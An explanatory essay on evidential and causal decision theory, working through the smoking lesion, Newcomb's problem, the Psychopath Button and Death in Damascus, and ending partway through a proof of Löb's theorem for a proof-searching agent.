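# Evidential decision theory and its counterfactuals when actions are correlated with hidden facts

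## How does evidential decision theory score an action?

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a rule for choosing between actions. An agent that follows it works out how well it should expect things to go given each action it could take, then picks the action with the best expected result. The choice is uncontroversial in most everyday decisions but odd in some unusual ones. One of the oddest examples comes from the forum post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a fault in its own logic. The agent thinks such a fault very unlikely, and the only other route, through a stream, is worse. Yet the agent becomes certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it doesn't cross.

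Explaining how a sensible-looking rule leads there takes some machinery, beginning with the sum that produces an action's score.

### The formula

Here, an action is something the agent can decide to do, and the agent takes exactly one of the available actions. An outcome is a description of how things turn out, detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The utility U(o) of an outcome o is a number that represents how much the agent values it.

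An outcome's utility can differ from its value in money. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* describes someone stuck outside on a cold night who needs exactly $1 for the bus. A stranger offers her either the dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 on heads. The flip is worth $1.01 on average, but she may reasonably take the dollar, because it gets her home and a second dollar would add very little. If $1 has a utility of 100 for her and $2.02 has a utility of 102, the flip's expected utility is only 51.

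The last ingredient is conditional probability. P(o|a), the probability of o given a, is P(o and a) divided by P(a): of all the probability that the agent gives to taking action a, the share in which o also comes about. These probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. The score of an action is then

V(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. This is the action's conditional expected utility, and under EDT the agent should take the action for which it is highest.

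The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who gave the theory its classic statement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), called the quantity V desirability. V applies to any proposition, including those the agent can't control. A sports fan, for example, can work out V for the proposition that an injured player will be on the field tonight by weighing the pleasure of seeing him against the chance that he is playing before he has healed. V measures how welcome the news would be, so theorists speak of a proposition's "news value". Jeffrey thought the same was true of one's own actions. In his view, preferring one act to another just is preferring to hear that one has done it, "for you make the news". Gallow quotes this line in *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* in order to dispute it.

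### A student and an exam

Suppose a student gains 10 from passing an exam and pays 2 in effort if she studies. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 40% chance if she doesn't. Passing after studying is worth 8 to her, failing after studying −2, passing without studying 10, and failing without studying 0. So

V(study) = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7

V(don't study) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4,

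and she should study.

If she instead uses a single, unconditional chance of passing, say 0.6, for both actions, studying scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4 and not studying scores 0.6 × 10 = 6. For any chance p, studying scores 10p − 2 and not studying scores 10p, so studying always scores 2 points lower, which is the amount subtracted for effort.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a bad argument against studying. It says that studying is wasted effort whether the student is going to pass or fail, so she may as well not bother. The argument appeals to dominance, the principle that an action is better if it is better in every state of the world. Dominance fails here because the state, passing or failing, depends on whether she studies.

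Leonard Savage did the sum with unconditional probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He knew about this problem and required the states to be independent of the actions, so the student would have to replace her table with one that met this requirement. Jeffrey's formula lets her keep the table and change the probabilities from row to row. *Decision Theory* reports that Jeffrey also worried people might face decisions for which they could not find independent states.

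### Why the division into states does not matter

A partition is a way of dividing up the possibilities so that exactly one of them holds: pass or fail, rain or no rain. Jeffrey's score comes out the same for every partition, and the reason is short. Start from the finest division there is, into complete possible worlds w, each with its own utility, and define V(a) as Σ P(w|a) U(w). Now take any coarser partition into states s. For a world w that lies inside s, P(w|a) equals P(s|a) multiplied by P(w|a and s). Collecting the worlds state by state gives

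V(a) = Σ P(s|a) V(a and s),

with the same total as before.

The student can check this by considering easy and hard exam papers separately. Suppose the two are equally likely whatever she does, and that if she studies, she is certain to pass an easy paper and 80% likely to pass a hard one. Studying is then worth 8 if the paper is easy and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6 if it is hard, which averages to 7. If she doesn't study, suppose her chances of passing are 70% on an easy paper and 10% on a hard one. Not studying is then worth 7 if the paper is easy and 1 if it is hard, which averages to 4. Both averages match her earlier scores.

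Savage's kind of sum, Σ P(s) U(a and s), lacks this property, which is why it needs the restriction on states. David Lewis pointed out an extreme case in which all the worlds in each state have the same utility. Once the state is given, the action makes no further difference to utility, so every action gets the same score. A theorist who uses such a sum has to explain which partitions are right.

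Jeffrey's formula can be applied without specifying states. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* asks for the value of a choice between £10 for certain and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, where nobody tosses the coin if you take the £10. The states are hard to specify because "the coin lands heads" makes little sense on the first option. But you can list the possible outcomes of each option and weight them directly by their probabilities. If utility is proportional to money, with one unit per pound, both options have a value of 10.

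EDT also has a more philosophical attraction. Its formula contains only probabilities and utilities, so a theorist who uses it never has to say what a cause is. Many have wanted to avoid that, and Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy altogether. And since an action's score is its desirability, EDT amounts to the advice to do whatever you would find most desirable, which is slightly awkward for its opponents to reject. Even Lewis, who opposed EDT, called Jeffrey's theory "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical", though he added that it was not quite right.

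### The causal alternative

Lewis objected that evidential decision theory ignores why an action and a state go together. Studying raises the probability of passing because it helps the student to pass. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, that also raises the probability of heads on the next toss, but the first toss does not influence the second. Conditional probability does not distinguish between these two kinds of connection, so an agent that uses it may choose an action because the action is a good sign, which Lewis called "managing the news". In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the cases that philosophers argue over, the action is evidence about a state that it does not influence.

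Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should take the action whose causal effects one expects to be best, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. Lewis's version works with what he called dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. The score is

Σ P(K) U(a and K).

Three hypotheses are enough for the student's case: she would pass whether or not she studied (probability 0.4), she would pass only if she studied (0.5), or she would fail either way (0.1). Studying yields 8 under the first two hypotheses and −2 under the third, so its expected value is 7. Not studying yields 10 under the first and 0 under the other two, so its expected value is 4. CDT and EDT give the same values here.

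Their agreement depends on the assumption that her decision to study is no evidence about which hypothesis is true. Gallow shows this by writing Jeffrey's score as a sum over the same hypotheses, Σ P(K|a) V(a and K). CDT differs from EDT only in using P(K) in place of P(K|a).

Suppose that able students also tend to be studious. Given that she studies, the three hypotheses have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; given that she doesn't, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If she thinks it equally likely that she will study or not, the unconditional probabilities are still 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and the causal scores are still 7 for studying and 4 for not studying. The evidential scores are now 7 and 2, because not studying has become a sign of lower ability. Studying still scores higher under both theories. But if the effort of studying subtracts 6 from the value of the outcome instead of 2, the evidential scores become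 3 and 2 while the causal ones become 3 and 4. Studying then scores higher under EDT, but not studying scores higher under CDT. This is a Newcomb-like problem, a decision in which an action is evidence about a relevant fact that it does not cause.

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, wrote CDT differently, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. They weighted each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then o would happen". This is perhaps the most natural version, but it works only if there is a fact about what would happen. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of paying $100 for a $1 bet on a coin toss. If it is indeterminate how the coin would land, then neither "I would lose $99" nor "I would lose $100" is true. Both get probability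 zero, so this terrible bet scores 0, the same as declining it. Lewis's formula avoids the problem because his hypotheses can specify the chance of each result instead of a definite result. Where there is a definite result, the two versions coincide.

A third version uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) weight outcomes by P(s|do(a)), the probability of a state s when an intervention sets the action to a. The intervention can change the action's effects but not its causes. In the example of the studious student, her ability is a cause of her studying, so do(study) does not increase it.

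### Two ways of supposing

To use any of these formulas, the agent supposes that it takes some action and considers what follows. The formulas differ in the kind of supposing, and ordinary English has the same distinction. Almost anyone will accept "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", since somebody certainly shot Kennedy. But only a person who believes in something like a second gunman standing by will accept "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

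The first sentence is an indicative conditional. To judge it, we add the supposition to what we already believe and adjust our other beliefs to fit, so we still believe the assassination happened but conclude that someone else did it. The second is a subjunctive, or counterfactual, conditional. To judge it, we consider a world like the actual one up to the moment in question, make the smallest change that lets the supposition be true, and work out what would have happened next.

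*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the same point with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we suppose this indicatively, we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, because we know that he didn't. If we suppose it subjunctively, we conclude that he would have used them and might have won the war.

EDT uses the indicative reading, which conditional probability expresses numerically, while CDT uses the subjunctive one. But an EDT agent still has to evaluate actions it will not take, so in a broad sense it also has a view of what would happen if it acted differently. This report uses "counterfactual expectation" for the utility an agent expects an action would bring, however the agent calculates it. For an EDT agent, this is V(a). When the agent at the bridge concludes that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, it has treated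 its crossing as something it might learn and asked what else would then have to be true.

### Actions with probability zero

V(a) is undefined if the agent gives action a probability zero, because P(o|a) is P(o and a) divided by P(a), and both are then zero. A student who is certain that she won't study therefore cannot use the formula to find out whether not studying is a mistake.

For people this may seem a technicality, since hardly anyone is that sure of what they will do while still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that a deliberating agent has no probabilities for its own options at all, which would rule out EDT. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that agents may have such probabilities but that CDT can do without them. Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT clearly can, because the probability of "if I were to do a, then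 o would happen" is not calculated by dividing by P(a). It is less clear that Lewis's version can. If U(a and K) is itself an average over the worlds in which a and K both hold, calculating it also requires dividing by zero when P(a) is zero, unless a and K together settle everything of value.

The gap is much more serious for an agent that is a deterministic program and knows its own code. A sufficiently accurate description of such an agent and its surroundings gives probability zero to every action except the one it will take, so the agent can score fewer actions as its self-knowledge improves. Mathematicians have extended conditional probability to conditions of probability zero, but the ratio formula no longer determines the values there, so they have to be specified some other way. The EDT agent in *Troll Bridge* instead follows a rule that if it ever gives an action probability zero,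 it takes that action immediately. As long as its beliefs are sound, it can then never be certain that it won't take a given action, so every action has a score.

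## When should a correlation with a hidden fact change what you do?

### The smoking lesion

Suppose smoking is harmless and is correlated with lung cancer only because some people have a lesion that tends to cause both. Susan knows this, enjoys smoking, and is deciding whether to smoke. Almost everyone who hears the story thinks she should, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who disagrees.

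According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies promoted a similar story as fact in the 1950s, suggesting that a genetic disposition caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. They assumed that people who believed this would keep smoking, but an EDT agent who believed it might have quit.

To see why, let smoking be worth 1 to Susan and cancer −100. She thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion. If she smokes, that rises to 60%, and if she abstains, it falls to 10%. (These figures fit together if she starts out 20% confident that she will smoke.) People with the lesion get cancer half the time, and people without it 1% of the time. So

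P(cancer|smoke) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.304

P(cancer|abstain) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.059,

and her evidential scores are

V(smoke) = 1 − 30.4 = −29.4

V(abstain) = −5.9.

CDT uses the unconditional chance of the lesion for both actions. Her chance of cancer is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108 whatever she does, so smoking scores 1 − 10.8 = −9.8 and abstaining scores −10.8. The difference of 1 is the pleasure of smoking.

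Under EDT, abstaining scores 23.5 higher than smoking. The evidential scores would be the same if smoking itself caused the extra cancer, which people find hard to accept. Susan would give up something she enjoys to avoid a sign of a disease, even though avoiding the sign does nothing to prevent the disease.

### The tickle defence

The best-known defence of EDT is that a careful EDT agent would not use those numbers. The lesion presumably leads people to smoke by giving them a craving. Susan can tell whether she has the craving, and once she takes it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the noticeable inner sign, or "tickle". Ellery Eells developed it in the early 1980s.

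Suppose Susan feels the craving and 60% of people who feel it have the lesion. Smoking still scores −29.4, but abstaining now scores −30.4, because someone who resists the craving is just as likely to have the lesion as someone who gives in. For any probability t of having the lesion given the craving, her chance of cancer is 0.01 + 0.49t whether or not she smokes, so smoking scores 1 higher.

Eells's argument doesn't need an actual itch or craving. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general version, in which T is a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells called a metatickle. If the lesion L can influence the choice only through those beliefs and desires, then

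P(smoke|T and L) = P(smoke|T and not L).

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so P(L|smoke and T) = P(L|T). An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires is already certain of T, so its choice gives it no further evidence about L, and EDT and CDT agree.

Neal suspects that the tickle defence is too clever. In his view, people who say that Susan should smoke are probably thinking about what smoking causes, and the defence looks like a way of removing causes from their reasoning afterwards. He may well be right about what people are thinking. But the defence is a claim about which action EDT favours, and it could be true even if nobody's intuition is based on it.

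A more serious worry is that the lesion could work in some other way. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent, who knows its own beliefs and desires, would never face this kind of problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational, whose choices are influenced by something besides their beliefs and desires, or who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) replies that causal decision theory is demanding too, since its user has to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He thinks it is fair to assume an agent that can meet these demands when comparing the two theories at their best.

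The lesion might also affect which decision rule people use. Eells dismissed this possibility because he thought a rational person's rule would not depend on such things. Arif Ahmed, a prominent defender of EDT, argued that the lesion can't be working through the rule because it must also promote smoking among people who have never heard of it, and for them EDT and CDT lead to the same choice.

Neal answers both with a story in which everyone has heard of the lesion and everyone wants to smoke. Smokers and non-smokers now differ only in how they reason about the decision, and the lesion makes people more likely to reason like causal decision theorists. Since everyone wants to smoke, Susan's desire is no evidence that she has the lesion, but deciding to smoke would be, so EDT again seems to favour abstaining. In reply to Eells's point about rational people, Neal remarks that the debate over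 decision theory has shown that people can think carefully for decades and still get it wrong.

### Is the case well posed for an agent that follows EDT?

Susan's figures of 60% and 10% describe people in general. If she follows EDT and knows that she does, they may not apply to her.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes this point with structural equations, a standard statistical tool for describing how each variable depends on its direct causes and its own random term. In his model of the lesion case, whether someone smokes can depend on the lesion, the decision theory they follow, and their beliefs about the world. But for anyone who follows EDT or CDT, the theory and beliefs determine the choice. So unless the lesion changes people's theories or beliefs, it can affect smoking only among people who follow neither theory, and the correlation comes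 from them.

In a population made up entirely of EDT agents with Susan's beliefs and desires, everyone makes the same choice. If they all abstain, there are no smokers to show how often smokers have the lesion, and P(lesion|smoke) runs into the problem of conditioning on an action with probability zero. The usual story therefore needs an agent that follows EDT but regards its own choice as typical of people who mostly don't. For reasons like this, some people think the case is badly posed and can't count against EDT. According to Neal, Ahmed similarly holds that anyone who can sense the tickle is not in a genuine smoking lesion problem.

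This seems right for an agent that is certain of its own decision rule. But a person can intend to follow EDT and still be unsure how she will actually reason, and in Neal's version the lesion affects that reasoning. Her choice is then still evidence about whether she has the lesion, and the original scores of −29.4 and −5.9 could be the right ones. The troll's bridge will raise a similar doubt about whether an agent ought to have the conditional probabilities it does.

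### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented another test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a predictor examined you and guessed what you would do. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, including that the predictor is usually right.

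| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability R, whichever choice you make, and that utility is proportional to money. Then

V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000.

With R = 0.9, EDT assigns an expected value of $900,000 to taking one box and $101,000 to taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever R is above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than a coin toss. An EDT agent takes one box whenever doing so raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000.

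Under CDT, taking both boxes has the higher expected value however accurate the predictor is. If you give probability p to the million being there, taking one box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6. Neal doubts this, and an experiment he describes suggests that people don't need a near-perfect predictor to take only one box. Shafir and Tversky (1992) told 40 participants that a computer program had studied their earlier answers, and that 92% of people who took one box had found the large prize, compared with 17% of those who took both. About 65% of the participants took one box. But the program didn't exist and the prize was worth only about a dollar, so it is hard to know how seriously anyone thought about the choice.

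### Dominance and riches

The main argument for taking both boxes is a dominance argument. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who has seen inside the box and can signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You already know what she would advise, so you might as well follow that advice now, even if she doesn't exist.

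The student who decided not to study also used a dominance argument, and it was a bad one because studying would have helped her pass. Taking one box does nothing to fill it, so an EDT supporter needs a different reply to the dominance argument for taking both. Ahmed replies that your choice is evidence about the contents before you learn what is in the box, but not afterwards. These are different decision problems, so they can have different answers. Insisting that the answer must stay the same because your choice has no causal effect on the contents in either problem assumes that only causal effects matter, which is the point in dispute.

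This reply has the strange consequence that EDT can lead an agent to pay to avoid information. Suppose someone threatens to show you the contents of the box unless you pay $100,000. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see. If you now think the million is as likely to be there as not, looking is therefore worth $501,000 on average. Paying and then taking one box is worth more, at $900,000 − $100,000 = $800,000.

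If taking the lesion test is no evidence about whether she has the lesion, EDT implies that Susan should be willing to pay up to 3.9 to avoid being tested. Being tested and then smoking is worth 0.2 × (−49) + 0.8 × 0 = −9.8, while abstaining without the test is worth −5.9. Neal thinks the opposite, that an EDT agent would pay a small sum to find out whether it has the lesion and then smoke regardless. Paying to avoid the test is no more attractive than what Neal describes.

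People who take one box taunt those who take both by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Most people who take one box leave with a million, most who take both leave with a thousand, and everyone can foresee this. Ahmed and Huw Price argue that taking one box is therefore rational, because it has the better average return.

Two-boxers reply that the comparison is unfair. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. The one-boxers were rich because the predictor offered them a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The two-boxers had to choose between nothing and $1,000, and they took the better of the two.

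In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer makes this reply to a one-boxer and then reminds her of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. In that game, the predictor also fills the other box for people it expects to leave the thousand behind, so the people who leave it tend to end up richer. But an EDT agent who can see the contents takes both boxes, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about them. If getting rich showed that a choice was rational, this game would count against EDT.

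In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis considered whether two-boxers could use the taunt against EDT. They would need a predictor that richly rewards people for choices that EDT counts as irrational. He concluded that no such case is possible, because once the predictor convincingly announces which choice it has rewarded, that choice becomes good news and EDT counts it as rational. This protects EDT agents from the taunt but doesn't show that they are right. Bales, in *Richness and rationality* (2018), likewise argues that the taunt cannot settle the debate. One-boxers compare people who chose differently, while two-boxers compare what the same person could have got from the same boxes.

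### Can deliberation remove the correlation?

The tickle defence can also be applied to Newcomb's problem. The predictor must have noticed something about you that leads to your choice. If that feature works through your beliefs and desires, and you know what these are, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the opaque box. An EDT agent with this self-knowledge would take both boxes. Jeffrey similarly said that your choice may be evidence about the box at the start of deliberation, but that you act on the probabilities you have at the end.

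Huttegger points out that neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained how an agent gets from the start of deliberation to the end. Brian Skyrms had built a simple model of this process, but the agent in it often gets stuck.

In Skyrms's model, the agent will eventually take both boxes with probability b, which rises while taking both has the higher evidential score and falls while taking one does. Let g be the probability of the million given one box minus its probability given both. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes nearly certain of what it will do, because by then it knows its own state of mind.

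Suppose the agent begins undecided, with b at one half and g at 0.8. Taking one box scores higher, so b falls. As b approaches zero, g shrinks too, and when g reaches 0.001 the two actions have the same score and b stops moving. If b fell any further, taking both boxes would score higher and b would rise again. The agent ends up almost sure that it will take one box, but it never decides. An agent that starts out nearly certain that it will take both boxes becomes fully certain of it, so the outcome depends on where the agent starts.

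Huttegger repairs this by letting g shrink for as long as the agent keeps deliberating, whether or not it is close to a decision, because an agent can learn about its own inclinations while still undecided. The agent may lean towards one box at first, as in Skyrms's model. But when the two scores become equal, g keeps falling. Taking both boxes then scores higher, b reverses direction, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both. Huttegger shows that this happens from almost any starting point and doesn't depend on the exact speeds at which b and g change.

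An EDT agent's choice then depends on whether g keeps shrinking. Huttegger thinks it should if the agent acts with "integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its probabilities, its utilities and a decision rule it accepts. But if you believe the predictor knows something about how you choose that you can't discover by reflection, g can stay large, and an EDT agent may still take one box. Huttegger doesn't think this belief is irrational, but he thinks it leaves you in an uncomfortable position, because part of your decision-making is hidden from you.

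This is a big concession, since in the usual version of the problem you believe that the predictor will probably be right about you however long you think. Huttegger's model explains how a self-aware agent might come to doubt that. It doesn't imply that an agent who still believes it should take both boxes.

### How the predictor does it

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people don't ask how the predictor works. His own answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the predictor's method.

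An ordinary statistical predictor could sort people into categories by facts such as education, birthplace and height. It would first trick a sample of people into thinking they faced the real problem, and record how many in each category took one box. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. By sometimes guessing at random, the predictor can be right about 77% of the time, whether a person takes one box or both. That is well above the 50.05% needed for EDT and CDT to disagree.

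You also have to believe that this accuracy applies to you. A philosophy student might know that the predictor asked her only whether she studies philosophy, and that philosophy students usually take both boxes. She could then work out before deciding that the opaque box is probably empty, so an EDT agent in her place would take both boxes. Neal shows that participants can avoid this if they know little enough about the categories, for instance if they know nothing that distinguishes one category from another.

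He argues that you should take both boxes in such cases. His example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading habits and much else. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. You don't know which of these matter, or why they correlate with people's choices. But you would take both boxes if you knew all the causal connections, whatever they were, so you should take both without knowing them. This repeats the imaginary friend's argument, and Ahmed's reply still applies.

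Neal's second example puts more pressure on one-boxers. Here the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take both. You know that the majority is 80%, but not which choice it favours. If you consider yourself typical and start with even odds, then

P(most take one box|you take one box) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

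So under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. But either everybody finds a million or nobody does. Either way, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, so one-boxers can't object that two-boxers end up poorer.

An EDT supporter could say that this compares the wrong people. You don't know whether you live in a population of one-boxers or two-boxers, and taking one box is a sign that you live in the richer one. I think this position is consistent, but it means giving up the claim that one-boxers do better than two-boxers in the same population.

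Neal also sides with CDT in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two prisoners each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight years. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* imagines a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Under EDT, her expected sentence is 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 years if she confesses, so she stays silent. Under CDT, she confesses because that shortens her sentence whatever her partner does.

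Neal reaches a different answer for a predictor that is almost never wrong. People's decisions can depend on small things, such as happening to remember something, so he thinks a predictor could reach an accuracy like 99.99% only by simulating a person's thoughts in detail. If a good enough simulation would be conscious, as he assumes, you can't tell whether you are the person or the simulation.

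If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real person's box. With even odds of being either, the causal advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $499,500.

So CDT and EDT both favour one box, and Neal concludes that CDT gives the right answer for both kinds of predictor. The odds of being the simulation needn't be even, since a chance of about 0.001 would be enough. The argument depends much more on the simulation caring what happens to the real person. If it doesn't care, you should choose as though you were the real person, and CDT favours both boxes again. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre between two people with nearly identical thoughts.

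### Scoring the theories themselves

Sjölander complains that philosophers often declare one decision theory better than another without saying how they measure success. He proposes scoring a decision theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility people would receive if a policy-maker got everyone in a population to follow d, perhaps through education.

He also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise the utility it expects for itself in particular. In his framework, CDT maximises the average for the whole population. If smoking would make 60% of people better off and 40% worse off by the same amount, everyone would smoke under CDT, but only the 60% would under personal decision theory.

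Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as any other theory if agents have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and if a decision theory affects people's utility only through the actions they take. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as EDT. With Susan's numbers, average utility is −9.8 if everyone smokes and −10.8 if everyone abstains.

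The result for personal decision theory is less impressive than it sounds. Its followers have correct beliefs only if they know exactly what would happen to them after each action, while followers of causal decision theory need only know the averages. It would be surprising if the better-informed agents did worse. Causal decision theorists also normally have in mind an agent's own probabilities about its own situation, so they may see little difference between the two theories. Sjölander suspects that some of them have meant something like personal decision theory all along.

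In Newcomb's problem the second assumption can fail, because your decision theory may influence the prediction as well as your choice. Let Δ be how much following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects you to take both boxes. CDT scores higher if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is again 0.001. If the predictor uses only facts such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT wins by $1,000. If the prediction follows your decision theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT wins by $999,000.

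This fits fairly well with Neal's division between statistical predictors and simulators. But a two-boxer can accept Sjölander's result and still take both boxes. The policy-maker chooses a theory before the predictor makes its prediction, when it may well be worth becoming a one-boxer. Someone standing in front of the boxes faces a different choice, because the prediction has already been made.

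### Cases that count against CDT

Most of the awkward cases so far have been problems for EDT. In 2007 Andy Egan published some that are problems for CDT, and the best known is the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

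In *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood assigns values to the outcomes. Pressing is worth −90 if Paul is a psychopath and 10 if he isn't, and not pressing is worth 0. If p is his current probability of being a psychopath, pressing has a causal score of 10 − 100p, which is positive when p is below 0.1. So if Paul thinks the chance is 5%, pressing scores 5, and he should press according to causal decision theory. Most people find this absurd, since pressing would be strong evidence that he is about to kill himself. EDT instead uses the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses. If that is 95%, pressing scores −85, so he shouldn't press.

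*Egan and Agents* describes the result as a dilemma, because EDT seems wrong about the lesion and CDT seems wrong about the button. It proposes a modified EDT in which an agent first checks whether its conditional probabilities would mislead it about something its action doesn't affect. If they would, the agent replaces them with made-up ones that are equal for every action.

Jeffrey had suggested another test, which was to make only "ratifiable" choices, those that still look best on the supposition that you have made them. Wedgwood points out that this doesn't help Paul. Not pressing looks better if he supposes that he will press, and pressing looks better if he supposes that he won't, because he can then be confident that he isn't a psychopath.

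A defender of CDT can use this instability to soften the objection. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains, Paul can't just decide to press, because as he comes to favour pressing he should become more confident that he is a psychopath. He can't settle on not pressing either. One suggestion is that he should remain undecided, and with Wedgwood's numbers the two options are equally good when p is exactly 0.1. CDT then doesn't recommend pressing, but it also doesn't recommend not pressing, which most people think is the right choice. Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT. Other critics argue that CDT agents will accept bets that are sure to lose them money.

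Unstable cases also limit Huttegger's attempt to reconcile EDT and CDT. In Khan's example, Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. You are in Damascus now. Survival adds 10 to your utility, and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. An EDT agent stays, because Death will probably find it in either city and staying avoids the loss of 1. A CDT agent wavers, because as soon as it leans towards one city, the other looks safer.

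Khan shows that Huttegger's kind of deliberation doesn't reliably lead the two agents to the same choice here. Once your choice is no longer evidence about the hidden fact, taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is better by $1,000 whatever you think is in the opaque box, but staying in Damascus is better only if you think the chance that Death is there is below 55%. So the agent's choice can depend on exactly how its deliberation removed the correlation.

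## What goes wrong when an agent can prove things about its own choice?

Susan doesn't know whether she has the lesion, and the player in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box. But an agent can also go wrong when it has all the relevant facts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent wants as much money as possible and knows its situation completely, yet some natural ways of programming it make it take the $5.

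The agent is a computer program that has its own source code and the code of the world around it. A trick called quining lets a program contain a copy of its own code. The agent decides without probabilities, by searching for mathematical proofs of what follows if it takes each action. Since the agent is part of the world, some of these proofs are about what it will do.

### What PA can prove about its own proofs

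The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. PA's language covers only numbers, addition and multiplication, but numbers can encode text. Kurt Gödel used such an encoding to translate statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and the same method works for programs. So PA can prove that a certain program outputs 5, and it can also prove things about itself.

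The sentence □X means "X is provable in PA". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses the difference between □X, which PA can use inside a proof, and our own remark from outside that PA proves X. Three facts connect them:

1. If PA proves X, then PA proves □X, because PA can check the proof line by line.
2. PA proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y.
3. PA proves that if □X, then □□X.

Most mathematicians believe that PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. They therefore accept "if □X, then X" for every sentence X. Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that PA itself proves "if □X, then X" only for sentences X that it also proves.

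The proof uses a self-referring sentence S, which amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then X". Gödel's methods supply such a sentence, and PA proves that S is equivalent to □S → X. Now assume that PA proves □X → X, and reason inside PA:

1. Suppose □S. Then □(□S → X), because S is equivalent to □S → X. We also have □□S, so □X follows. This shows that □S → □X.
2. By assumption □X → X, so □S → X.
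3. But □S → X is equivalent to S, so PA has now proved S.
4. Since PA proves S, it also proves □S.
5. From □S and □S → X, PA proves X.

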